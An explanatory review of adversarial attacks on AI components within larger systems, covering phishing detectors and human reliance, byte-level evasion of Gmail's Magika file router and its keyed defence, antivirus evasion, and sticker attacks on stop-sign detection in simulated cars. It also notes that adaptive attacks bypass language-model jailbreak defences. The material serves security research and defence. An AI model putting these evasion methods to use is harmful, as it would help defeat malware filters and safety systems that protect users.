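# Security of AI components and human-machine teams under attack and defence

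## AI components, human-machine teams and how attacks on them are measured

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and mail providers build trained AI models into larger systems, where each model usually does one narrow job, such as sorting messages, reading road signs or marking a suspicious patch on a scan. Some of these systems face people who want to fool them. A spammer wants the mail filter to pass an advertisement, and a fraudster wants a forged payment to look ordinary. Adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can mislead trained models and how to stop them, is about two decades old, and most of it concerns the model by itself. The risk of harm also depends on the software around the model and on the people who act on its output, so a system can be much safer than the model inside it, or less safe.

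A phishing page, for example, imitates a known brand's login page to collect passwords. When someone follows a link to such a page, a detector analyses it first. If the detector doesn't flag the page, the person sees it and decides whether to enter a password. The detector is an *AI component*, a trained model that does one job inside a larger system. The *integrated system* is the detector plus everything that turns its output into action: the browser, the lists of known bad addresses, the warning screen, the analysts who review doubtful cases, and the person at the keyboard. That person and the detector form a *human-machine team*, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems that share a task and influence each other's decisions. For instance, someone who has learned that the detector catches most fakes may look less carefully at the pages it lets through.

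Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, studied how people respond to phishing pages that a detector has failed to block. A security company gave them screenshots of real phishing pages that had got past the stricter threshold of its deployed detector. The researchers showed 18 of these, mixed with two genuine pages, to 126 volunteers who did not know that the survey was about phishing. The volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4. The first five averaged about 4.5, and on the first four, people with IT expertise did no better than amateurs. A crude imitation of Netflix near the end scored much lower. These results are weak evidence about phishing in general, because the researchers picked the pages by hand and most of the company's examples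 were poorly made. They also put the most convincing pages first, so the effect of a page's quality cannot be separated from that of the volunteers' growing suspicion. Still, ratings varied widely among pages that had all evaded the detector.

### Adversarial examples and robust training

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered or built on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term in this broad sense. Much of the research literature uses a narrower one, in which the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and looks for the smallest change that alters the output:

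minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, y is the correct label, f( ) is the model's answer to an input, and δ is the list of changes the attacker adds. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for some measure of size. Two common measures are the number of pixels changed and the largest change to any single pixel.

In practice researchers usually fix a budget ε for the size of the change and search for the most damaging change within it:

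maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The standard search, projected gradient descent, starts from a small random change. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a short step in that direction, trims the result back to within ε of the original, and repeats from the gradient step.

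Robust training, or adversarial training, puts this search inside the process that fits the model:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and the average is over the training data. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses the worst permitted change to each example. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite those changes. Training alternates between the two. Finding the worst change is computationally intractable in general, so the inner search is only approximate, which matters a good deal when judging claims that a model is robust.

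Robust training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robustly trained image model outperforms an undefended one only if the assumed kind of attacker is present at least 7.1% of the time.

### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker must work from the model's outputs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box attacks that read the model's confidence scores from those that see only its final decision. Both kinds adjust the input after each reply and can need many queries. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker avoids most of these queries by building the input against their own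 substitute model, then using it on the target in the hope that the two models share weaknesses.

An *adaptive attacker* knows what the defence is and changes the attack to beat it. This does not require access to the system's internals. For example, a spammer who notices that a filter blocks a certain word can adapt by misspelling it.

Researchers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found that some papers gave a white-box attacker the training data while others withheld it, and that a "black-box" attacker had ready-made models for the same task. They also question what the box contains, because an attacker who knows every parameter of a model may still have only partial knowledge of the system, for example by knowing nothing about the software that crops and rescales images before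 the model receives them. They recommend replacing the labels with a statement of whether the attacker's knowledge of each part of the system is perfect, limited or zero.

### From a fooled model to harm

The usual score for an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Everything hangs on the goal. For a phisher it might be that the detector passes the page, or that someone hands over a password, or that money leaves an account. The *system-level effect* is the harm that remains after the rest of the system, including people, has responded to the fooled model. A simple chain connects the two:

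P(harm) = P(model fooled) × P(person accepts the error) × P(nothing later stops it)

Suppose a phishing page gets past the detector 90% of the time, 30% of the people who then see it enter a password, and later safeguards, such as one-time codes, fail to stop the thief in half of those cases. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, or 13.5%, but a test of the detector alone would give an attack success rate of 90%.

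Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so the 0.3 has to be measured on people looking at pages that fooled this detector, not taken from a general survey of how often people fall for phishing. For example, suppose a phisher sends equal numbers of crude and faithful pages. The crude pages fool the detector 90% of the time and people 10% of the time, while the faithful ones fool the detector 30% of the time and people 90% of the time. Averaged separately, the detector fails on 60% of pages and people on 50%, which suggests that 30% of attempts get past both. The true figure is 18%, because most of the pages that fool the detector are crude ones, which people usually recognise. If the phisher then sends only faithful pages, a security team watching only the detector would record an improvement, since the success rate against it halves to 30%, but the rate against detector and person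 together rises to 27%.

An attacker can also choose inputs that raise several factors at once. In the first example, a more faithful page sent late on a Friday, when the recipient is hurried and the bank's fraud desk is short-staffed, might raise the product to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. That is more than four times the original harm, even though the detector performs exactly as before.

The middle factor depends on *reliance*, the extent to which a person acts on an AI system's output, regardless of how much they say they trust it. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research on what affects reliance. People rely on a model less after seeing it make conspicuous errors or when they are confident in their own judgement, and they tend to follow it under tight deadlines. Findings on task difficulty conflict. The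 factor therefore changes as people gain experience with a system, and the paper goes on to simulate attacks that exploit this change by timing their actions to human trust.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail. With p = 0.135, five attempts give 0.52 and twenty give 0.94. Even an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

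Attempts are seldom fully independent. If a detector always gives the same answer to the same page, resubmitting that page gains the attacker nothing, and a person who has spotted one fake grows warier. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. Defenders also have some control over n. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of every component. It suggests cutting off anyone who submits several bad inputs. In the example above, a lockout after three tries would limit the attacker's chance of success to 35%.

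The number of queries an attack uses is a poor guide to the effort it takes. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which teams tried to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams got a perfect score. The winners, two specialists, used only 320 queries but made their last submission on day 42, the final day. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, almost certainly by automating the work.

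### The case against testing models alone

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all of them assumed the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and could not find one. Someone restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers want the piracy to succeed. A spammer writes the whole message. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without any knowledge of machine learning.

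Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence against attacks it was not designed for. The defence, by Madry and colleagues, was the best available for a standard set of handwritten digits, and had withstood every attack that changed each pixel by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed every time against an attack that changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, with a median of six queries and no other access to the model. The simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the number of errors on ordinary inputs.

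Working inside a large company with full access to its systems, Evtimov and colleagues found that the weak points often lay in the programmed logic that combined the outputs of several models. One model would fail to reject an invalid input and the next would then process data it was not built to handle, a problem that making each model more accurate does not fix.

Other parts of a system can hinder an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that a spammer has to pass at Facebook. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of the post, and this is where the models that researchers usually attack are mostly used. Spammers generally cannot tell which layer blocked them. An attacker whose method needs thousands of quick queries runs into the first layer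 before learning anything about the content model.

The title of that paper is a claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, and the evidence for it needs careful reading. From the 9,174 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used old, simple tricks that required no gradients: blurred logos, cropping, odd lettering in the company name, or leaving the name out. But the detector might have confidently labelled a page built by successful optimisation as benign rather than uncertain, so this sample is poorly suited to finding such pages. In their 2023 presentation slides, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial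 Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see the model nor freely query it.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers about attacks on machine learning, or defences against such attacks, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images as test data and only 20% experimented on a real system.

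Human factors are studied even less. Fan and colleagues found that only nine of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples dated 2021 to 2025, or about one in a thousand, dealt meaningfully with them. The papers came from a list maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The team kept the 5,719 whose title or abstract contained a term such as "human", "trust" or "behavior". They then used software to score how close each abstract came in meaning to descriptions of six topics, including human perception, trust in AI and effects on decisions, applied a similarity threshold of 0.4, and checked the results manually. None of the nine papers fell under effects on decisions or humans in the loop.

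The exact number is uncertain. Words like "confidence" and "behavior" describe models as often as people, so the keyword filter removed few papers, and nearly all the sorting depended on the similarity score and the researchers' judgement. The list covers papers posted to one preprint server. The count for 2021 is zero, although Fan and colleagues cite a study from that year in which human readers judged manipulated medical images. Even if the method missed nine of every ten relevant papers, the true share would be only about 1%.

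### Why researchers still test the worst case

The case for worst-case testing is that weaker tests have made defences look stronger than they were. In the best-known example, *obfuscated gradients*, a defence makes the gradient useless to a standard attack, for instance by adding randomness, but does not remove the model's errors. The attack fails, and the model appears robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven with adapted attacks. Despite their criticism of worst-case testing, Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that turned out weaker than their inventors had reported. They also warn that if a defence appears to resist a white-box attacker better than a black-box one, the white-box attack was probably poor, since that attacker could always ignore the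 extra information. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows the same problem in language models, where stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompts meant to unlock forbidden behaviour.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whereas a failed one may only show that the tester gave up early. Keeping a model's details secret also protects it poorly, because details leak and attackers can build substitute models. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, partly dissented in it on these grounds. He thinks how often a model errs on ordinary data matters less for security than whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge is appropriate in research, but they object to companies' priorities and to treating the result as a forecast.

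Eykholt and colleagues argue that worst-case testing has separated the model from its system so thoroughly that a defence must be nearly perfect to count, while attacks face little scrutiny. They cite a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. The attack concealed its covering requests every time when the attacker could see all the access logs, but 25% of the time when the attacker could see only some of them. A doctor seeing 20 patients a day would observe about 140 of the more than 80,000 accesses in a week. The attacker also needs the internals of a security model that doctors and nurses have no reason to use, and asking for them would itself raise suspicion.

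Much of this dispute is about which factor in the chain to rely on. If researchers could establish that no attacker within the threat model fools a component more than once in a thousand attempts, the probability of harm by that route could not exceed 0.001 per attempt, however careless the people downstream. Almost no component comes near that. When a worst-case test puts the probability of fooling the component at 0.9, the probability of harm could be anywhere from zero to 0.9, and only a test of the remaining steps can narrow the range. Even a perfect component would leave some routes open. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which an image's content changes when the software shrinks it for the model. The system then misidentifies the image the attacker sent, even though the model labels the shrunken version correctly.

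## A file classifier inside Gmail's malware defences

A model can affect security even if it isn't designed to detect attacks. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file, which helps determine which malware scanner examines it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker makes Magika misidentify a file. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several had helped build Magika. The Gmail team gave permission in advance. The researchers attacked the model on its own, then sent a malicious file through the live Gmail service, and later worked with Google engineers to deploy a defence.

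### How an attachment reaches a scanner

The most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so Gmail splits the work into three stages. A fast signature check first looks for known features of malware. If it finds none, one or more routers identify the file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program. A scanner specialised for that type then looks for more sophisticated malware.

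Magika, one of the routers, is a small neural network that reads 512 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and gives a probability for each of 113 file types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024). (A byte is the basic unit of a stored file, a number from 0 to 255.) Its F1 score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications, was 99% on 1.2 million test files. Older tools rely on handwritten rules, which break easily. One such tool labelled a line of JavaScript as plain text because it had spaces around the equals sign. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that several million files a day reach scanners for Microsoft Office malware only because Magika sends them there. Adding the model therefore probably made Gmail safer against ordinary malware.

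Using Magika to route files also created a shortcut for attackers who know about it. An attacker trying to get a malicious PDF past a PDF scanner has to disguise what the file does without stopping it from working. Fooling Magika only requires making 1,536 bytes look like another type of file, and many of those bytes do not affect what the file does. Gmail might then send the PDF to a scanner for Windows programs, which is not designed to recognise malicious PDFs, and even a very good PDF scanner could not catch it because it would never receive the file.

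This kind of trick is older than the use of machine learning for routing. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012), Jana and Shmatikov took five simple viruses that scanners already recognised and changed only the parts of the files that describe their format and structure. They found 45 ways to evade detection, and each of the 36 scanners they tested was vulnerable to some of them. Three also worked on Gmail's scanner, although Jana and Shmatikov did not know which product Gmail was using.

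Criminals and spies also misroute files. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched threat reports for polyglots, files valid in two or more formats. They found 15 attacks that used them, including some by the North Korean group Lazarus, and collected 30 sample files. They also cite an earlier test in which four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that were both an image and a Java program. They suspect that the products identified only the image, but they cannot prove it. None of these attacks required gradients, which fits the claim that real attackers rarely compute them.

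### The search for bytes to change

White-box access is usually a pessimistic assumption, but here anyone could have had it because Google had published Magika's parameters as open-source software. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the same version, and they supported the guess by sending several files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's. The parameters were identical. An attacker could therefore download the model, compute gradients locally, and send nothing to Gmail until the file was ready.

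The search solves a version of the problem in the previous section, with the size of the change measured as the number of bytes altered:

minimise the number of nonzero entries in δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ still working as a file of type y

Here x is the original file, y its true type and f( ) Magika's answer. Unlike a slight change in a pixel's brightness, a small change to a byte can give it a completely different meaning, so the search uses the gradient only to shortlist promising changes. It tries a batch of them, keeps the one that pushes the model furthest from the right answer, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues adapted this procedure from one that two of them had helped devise for finding text that misleads language models.

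The first test did not require altered files to still work. Across 1,130 files, ten of each type, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. The second test allowed changes only where a format leaves room for them, such as in comments, and covered seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript. Reaching 90% then took 13 bytes, and with more changes every attack succeeded.

The 13-byte result may rest on only about 70 files across the seven formats, because Nasr and colleagues say they used the same 1,130 files throughout. Most of the files were probably harmless. They came from Magika's test set, which excluded any file from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploads with many antivirus products, if one of those products flagged it. Harmless files are still a reasonable test of Magika, because its task is to recognise the format and a malicious PDF is still a PDF. But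 the researchers confirmed only for the files in their Gmail demonstration that malware still worked after the changes.

### One malicious PDF in Gmail

The 90% figure is a success rate against Magika. For Gmail to deliver a malicious file, more has to go wrong:

P(delivery) = P(no signature matches) × P(file goes to the wrong scanner) × P(wrong scanner misses it)

Changing a file's bytes to fool Magika only partly affects the middle factor, because Gmail has other ways to identify a file. It blocks files with names ending in .exe outright, and it appears to send files with names ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies them.

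For the proof of concept, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that it would pass the signature check. They removed the .pdf extension and altered the file to mislead both Magika and traditional type-detection tools. They then sent it to a second account they owned, and Gmail delivered it.

This shows that the route existed, but one file is not enough to tell how often it would have worked. The researchers also report no result for the same PDF with its extension removed but its bytes unchanged, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

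The recipient still has to open the file. The altered PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a Linux operating system. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the missing extension. Some people would surely do so if the email gave a plausible reason, but the study did not test this. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many infections such a campaign would cause.

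### A defence that depends on a secret key

Gmail could have replaced the public model with a privately trained one. Nasr and colleagues tried this first, keeping the design and changing only the random elements of training. An attacker who developed ten-byte changes against one substitute model and used them on the private one succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90% with white-box access. But when the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose back towards the white-box level.

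Other ways of making the two models different failed for much the same reason. Giving the private model a different architecture made attacks harder, but an attacker could train substitutes with many architectures. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads also helped, but once the attacker had enough substitutes, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. An attacker could also reduce the computing power needed by sending probe files to narrow down the hidden positions.

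Robust training had a clearer drawback, which was lower accuracy on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the model was trained to withstand ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it was trained to withstand 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. Gmail's attachment scanner handles hundreds of billions of files a week. If the smaller loss carried over to real mail, the scanner would make two billion more mistakes for every 100 billion files.

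The defence Gmail adopted scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the model. It borrows from AES, a standard encryption method that works on blocks of 16 bytes. In each round, AES replaces the bytes in a block, moves them, mixes them and combines them with a secret key. The private model is trained on files scrambled with one key. An attacker who knows the whole procedure but not the key cannot tell how changing a given byte will change the model's input.

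The defence uses one round of AES, which normally has at least ten. In standard AES, changing one byte alters four bytes of the block after a full round and all 16 after two, so further rounds erase the similarities between files that the model has to learn from. One round is far too weak to keep a message secret, but here the attacker does not see the scrambled bytes. Nasr and colleagues report that one round does not heavily affect accuracy, while more rounds reduce it significantly. The extra processing takes less than a microsecond per file.

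In the test of the defence, the attacker had 512 substitute models, each with a different key, and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, these attacks worked on the private model only 20% of the time. In the first experiment, which is probably the closest comparison, changing five bytes succeeded 90% of the time. Some of the 20% may not be due to the attack, since enough random changes also cause errors.

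These results apply to attackers who work from the public model. Someone who stole the private model and its key could still attack it directly, and Nasr and colleagues accept that enough queries could also defeat it. They conclude that the open-source version gives an attacker "no advantage" in fooling the private one. That seems too strong for a test of one family of attacks, given how many published defences have later failed against attacks designed for them. In particular, they do not report using probe files to learn about the key, although they had used them to learn about the hidden reading positions.

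A key is a better secret than a model's design because Google can publish everything else and replace the key if it leaks. Replacing it would take time, since a model trained on files scrambled with one key would have to be retrained for another. The original Magika took just under seven days to train on one workstation, so retraining looks manageable.

### Are changed bytes a sensible measure?

Limiting the number of changed pixels has some justification for photographs, which should still look the same to a person, but that reason doesn't apply to malware. Nasr and colleagues point out that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is just as malicious if it still runs, and that a thousand changes inside a comment on a web page are as invisible as ten. They found that most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 free bytes within the first 2,048, so an attacker who needs to change 50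 bytes instead of five can usually do so.

Byte counts can also make an attack look more impressive than it is. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even one of several megabytes, so three bytes are a much larger share of its input than of the whole file. Thirteen bytes are about 0.8% of that input, which is unremarkable for an adversarial example.

Nasr and colleagues keep the measure because it shows how fragile a model is and lets them compare defences. That seems reasonable as long as nobody reads it as the resources an attacker needs. Computing power would be a better guide to those. If each of the 512 substitutes took as long to train as the original Magika, the attacker would need almost ten years on one workstation, or a week on 512. This estimate is probably too high, since the original model was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training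 data. Even so, the defence has turned an attack that needed one free download into one that needs a substantial budget and usually fails, an improvement that "from 5 bytes to 50" describes badly.

### What publishing the model cost and gained

Publishing the model had a fairly clear downside. It gave attackers an exact copy of a model that Gmail was using, which made the easiest version of the attack possible. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers might exploit the open model by making small changes to files.

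Keeping Magika private from the start would have made this attack harder, but Jana and Shmatikov found most of their exploits in commercial scanners whose code they could not see. Nasr and colleagues count their research as a benefit of publication, since it led to a stronger production model. This is weak evidence for publishing, because Google employees could have studied a private model just as well. A stronger argument is that publication let outsiders test and improve the software.

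Google's use of a public model and a different private one keeps most of the benefits, but it protects Google better than other users of the software. Anyone who downloads the public model and uses it unchanged to route suspicious files is in the position Gmail was in before the defence. VirusTotal, for example, runs Magika on every submission and can use its result to choose which files get an AI analysis of their code. Nasr and colleagues said they would release code for the defence, but each organisation would need to train its own model with its own key.

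This matters more as the software spreads, and Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported over a million downloads a month. The new version recognises more than 200 file types, and Google used its Gemini model to generate training examples of rare types. Neither the announcement nor the project page for Google's *Magika* mentions resistance to attack or the keyed defence. The project page confirms that Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about dangerous sites, use Magika to route files. The byte counts above come from the first version and may not hold exactly for the new one.

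### How strong are the other links?

Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the weakest stage in Gmail's malware defences. They regard making it impossible to fool as out of reach after a decade of failed attempts. Their aim is sensible, since there is little point in strengthening one stage far beyond the others. But they do not report how easily an attacker can defeat Gmail's signature check, other routers and specialised scanners, so readers cannot tell whether they achieved it. Tests of other malware detectors in 2026 suggest that some of these stages may be quite weak.

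Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee. The researchers could see only whether a product flagged a file. They used many of these results to train a model of each product, which predicted the small parts of a file that the product's verdict depended on. Malware altered in those parts evaded the products 84% of the time on average, and at least 75% of the time for every product. Two general-purpose methods succeeded only 9% and 21% of the time. Seven months later, they retested the altered files on the seven products they could still follow, and the average evasion rate had fallen by only about seven percentage points.

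These numbers are for scanning a file without running it. A product might still catch the malware once it starts, or after sending it to the vendor's servers for analysis. Yang and colleagues concentrated on malware whose detection depended on fewer than 20 critical bytes, although this covered 93% of their samples. They had no limit on queries, which is realistic for software that attackers can install on their own computers. Gmail has an advantage here because every trial has to pass through Google's servers.

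Other results may look more reassuring because they come from general-purpose attacks rather than tailored ones. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) used existing attack generators against the 70 antivirus engines then on VirusTotal. Most of the ten leading products held up well, while some of the others were easy to evade. These results could give a buyer a reason to choose a leading product, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies it first.

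Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, inserting the critical parts of malware into harmless programs. This set off false alarms in nine of the 11 products, on average 81% of the time. An attacker could use this method to overwhelm a security team with false alarms, or to convince people that their antivirus software is unreliable.

Commercial vendors reveal little about how their layers fit together, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a similar detector of their own in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. It checks signatures first. One model then examines the file without running it, and a second examines a record of what the file does on a simulated computer. They altered 700 malware samples and compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In the most robust version of the detector, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't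 know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Many products store their signatures on the user's computer, where an attacker can extract them, so the lower figure may often be the relevant one.

The same experiment shows that skipping checks to save time can weaken a whole system, much as routing did in Gmail. In the most robust version, every file that the first model did not flag as malware went on to the second, which took at least four seconds per file on average. Faster versions skipped the second model whenever the first rated a file as very likely harmless. The version that was quickest to train accepted a file if the first model put the chance of malware below about 4%, and it still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms. Under attack, however, fooling the first model was often enough to get past the whole system. The second model stopped almost none of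 the attacks that reached it, partly because the filtering had left it with few examples to learn from.

Ponte and colleagues did not attack the second model directly, so even their most robust version may be weaker than it looks. That version also takes four seconds per file, so scanning 100 billion files a week would need about 660,000 copies running around the clock. A mail provider of Gmail's size therefore has to use a faster component to select which files to examine more closely, and attackers will have a reason to target that component.

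## Altered traffic signs and the cars that read them

Unlike a mail filter, which usually judges a file once, a car approaching a stop sign records it dozens of times and can stop as long as it reads enough of those images correctly in time. An attack that makes the model misread some images can therefore still fail to make the car run the sign. Researchers have been altering traffic signs since at least 2017, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently misled a commercial car. For years, though, most studies only counted misread images.

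There are two main kinds of attack. A *hiding attack* adds stickers to a real sign so that the car misses it. An *appearing attack* makes the car report a sign that isn't there.

### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

If a vandal sticks printed patterns onto a stop sign, people can still read it, but the patterns may fool the car's *object detector*, a model that searches each camera frame for signs, vehicles and pedestrians. The detector processes each frame separately. A *tracker* then compares the results across frames, so that an error in a single frame doesn't add or remove a sign. If the tracker reports a stop sign, the *planner* chooses where to stop and the *controller* works out how hard to brake. Most cars with such systems also need a driver who watches the road and can override the system.

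The tracker's rules determine how many misses the car can tolerate. With one setting from Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, the tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Take a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with a camera that records 20 frames per second. The car moves 0.67 metres between frames. If it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

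13.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 15 metres

It therefore records about 45 frames from 45 metres before the stop line to the last point where it can still stop.

Suppose the detector misses the sign in the first 35 frames, recognises it in the next six and misses it in the last four. The attack has succeeded in 39 of 45 frames, or 87%. But the tracker accepts the sign at frame 39, about 19 metres from the line, and four misses are too few to make it drop the sign. The car stops unless the detector later misses the sign six times in a row.

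Conversely, an attack that fails in 75% of frames can still make the car run the sign. If the detector repeatedly recognises the sign in three frames and misses it in the next, all the way to the line, the tracker never gets the required four detections in a row.

### Published attacks in a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published hiding attacks would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs carrying three such attacks and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each of four detectors missed the signs in each of nine distance bands, and gave a simulated car the same failure rates. If a detector missed the sign 60% of the time in some band, the simulation deleted 60% of the detections there at random.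 The car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and ordinary controllers. It made ten runs for each attack at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on American roads with stop signs.

The car never ran a stop sign, although the five combinations of attack and detector had success rates from 5% to 71%, averaging about 45%, when the detectors were tested alone. The attacks mostly worked from too far away to keep the car from stopping. One of them hid the sign almost completely beyond 25 metres, but the detector recognised the sign 90% of the time between 20 and 15 metres, the last stretch in which a car at 30 mph could still stop.

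The 71% is also less impressive than it sounds. That detector, the old YOLO v2, missed an unaltered stop sign about 66% of the time, averaged over the same distance bands, because it could not recognise an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away. Between 10 and 20 metres, it recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks with the rest of the car in mind. An attacker optimises a pattern at many sizes, since the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, and earlier attacks gave every size equal weight. But a sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a steady speed v, with η frames per second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

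F(s) = (D₀ − fL/s) × η/v

The derivative, ηfL/(vs²), gives the number of frames at each size. Small sizes are much more common, so the redesigned attacks weight each size by 1/s². They also ignore distances where hiding the sign gains the attacker nothing, either because the car is already too close to stop or because the sign is so far away that the detector would miss it anyway.

| Detector | Speed | Runs in which the car ran the sign, original attack | Redesigned attack |
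|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70%, excluding three combinations in which the car did not reliably stop even for a plain sign. The 10% result needed a further adjustment to the pattern. Changing only the weighting achieved 20%, and changing only the choice of distances achieved 28%. Against the detectors by themselves, the full redesign added only 17 to 21 percentage points, so someone who looked only at those scores would have seen a moderate improvement.

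The original result of zero also depended on the car's settings. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, it needed 36 metres instead of 20 to stop from 35 mph. One of the original attacks then made it run the sign in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's rules. A published T-shirt pattern for hiding pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs as published and 82% after a redesign. The rest of the system can compensate for a fooled model, but how well it does so varies a lot with the object, the speed and the brakes. These tests were simulations in which the attacker knew the detector's internals, so they don't show how often the redesigned signs would work on a real car.

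### Attacks that take several steps

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proposes a general method for planning attacks that take the whole system into account. It applies to machines whose control software moves between a known set of states. The example is a car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, slowing, passing or parking, with different models guiding it in each state. The attacker tries to get the car into a target state as soon as possible, such as stopped on a busy road.

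In each state s, the attacker tries to force some action a† and succeeds with probability α. Otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway, which is action a with probability P(a|s). The chance that it moves to state s′ is

α × 1(a† leads to s′) + (1 − α) × Σ P(a|s) × 1(a leads to s′)

where 1( ) equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum is over the actions available in s. This makes the attacker's problem a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence, and existing methods can compute the best action to attempt in every state.

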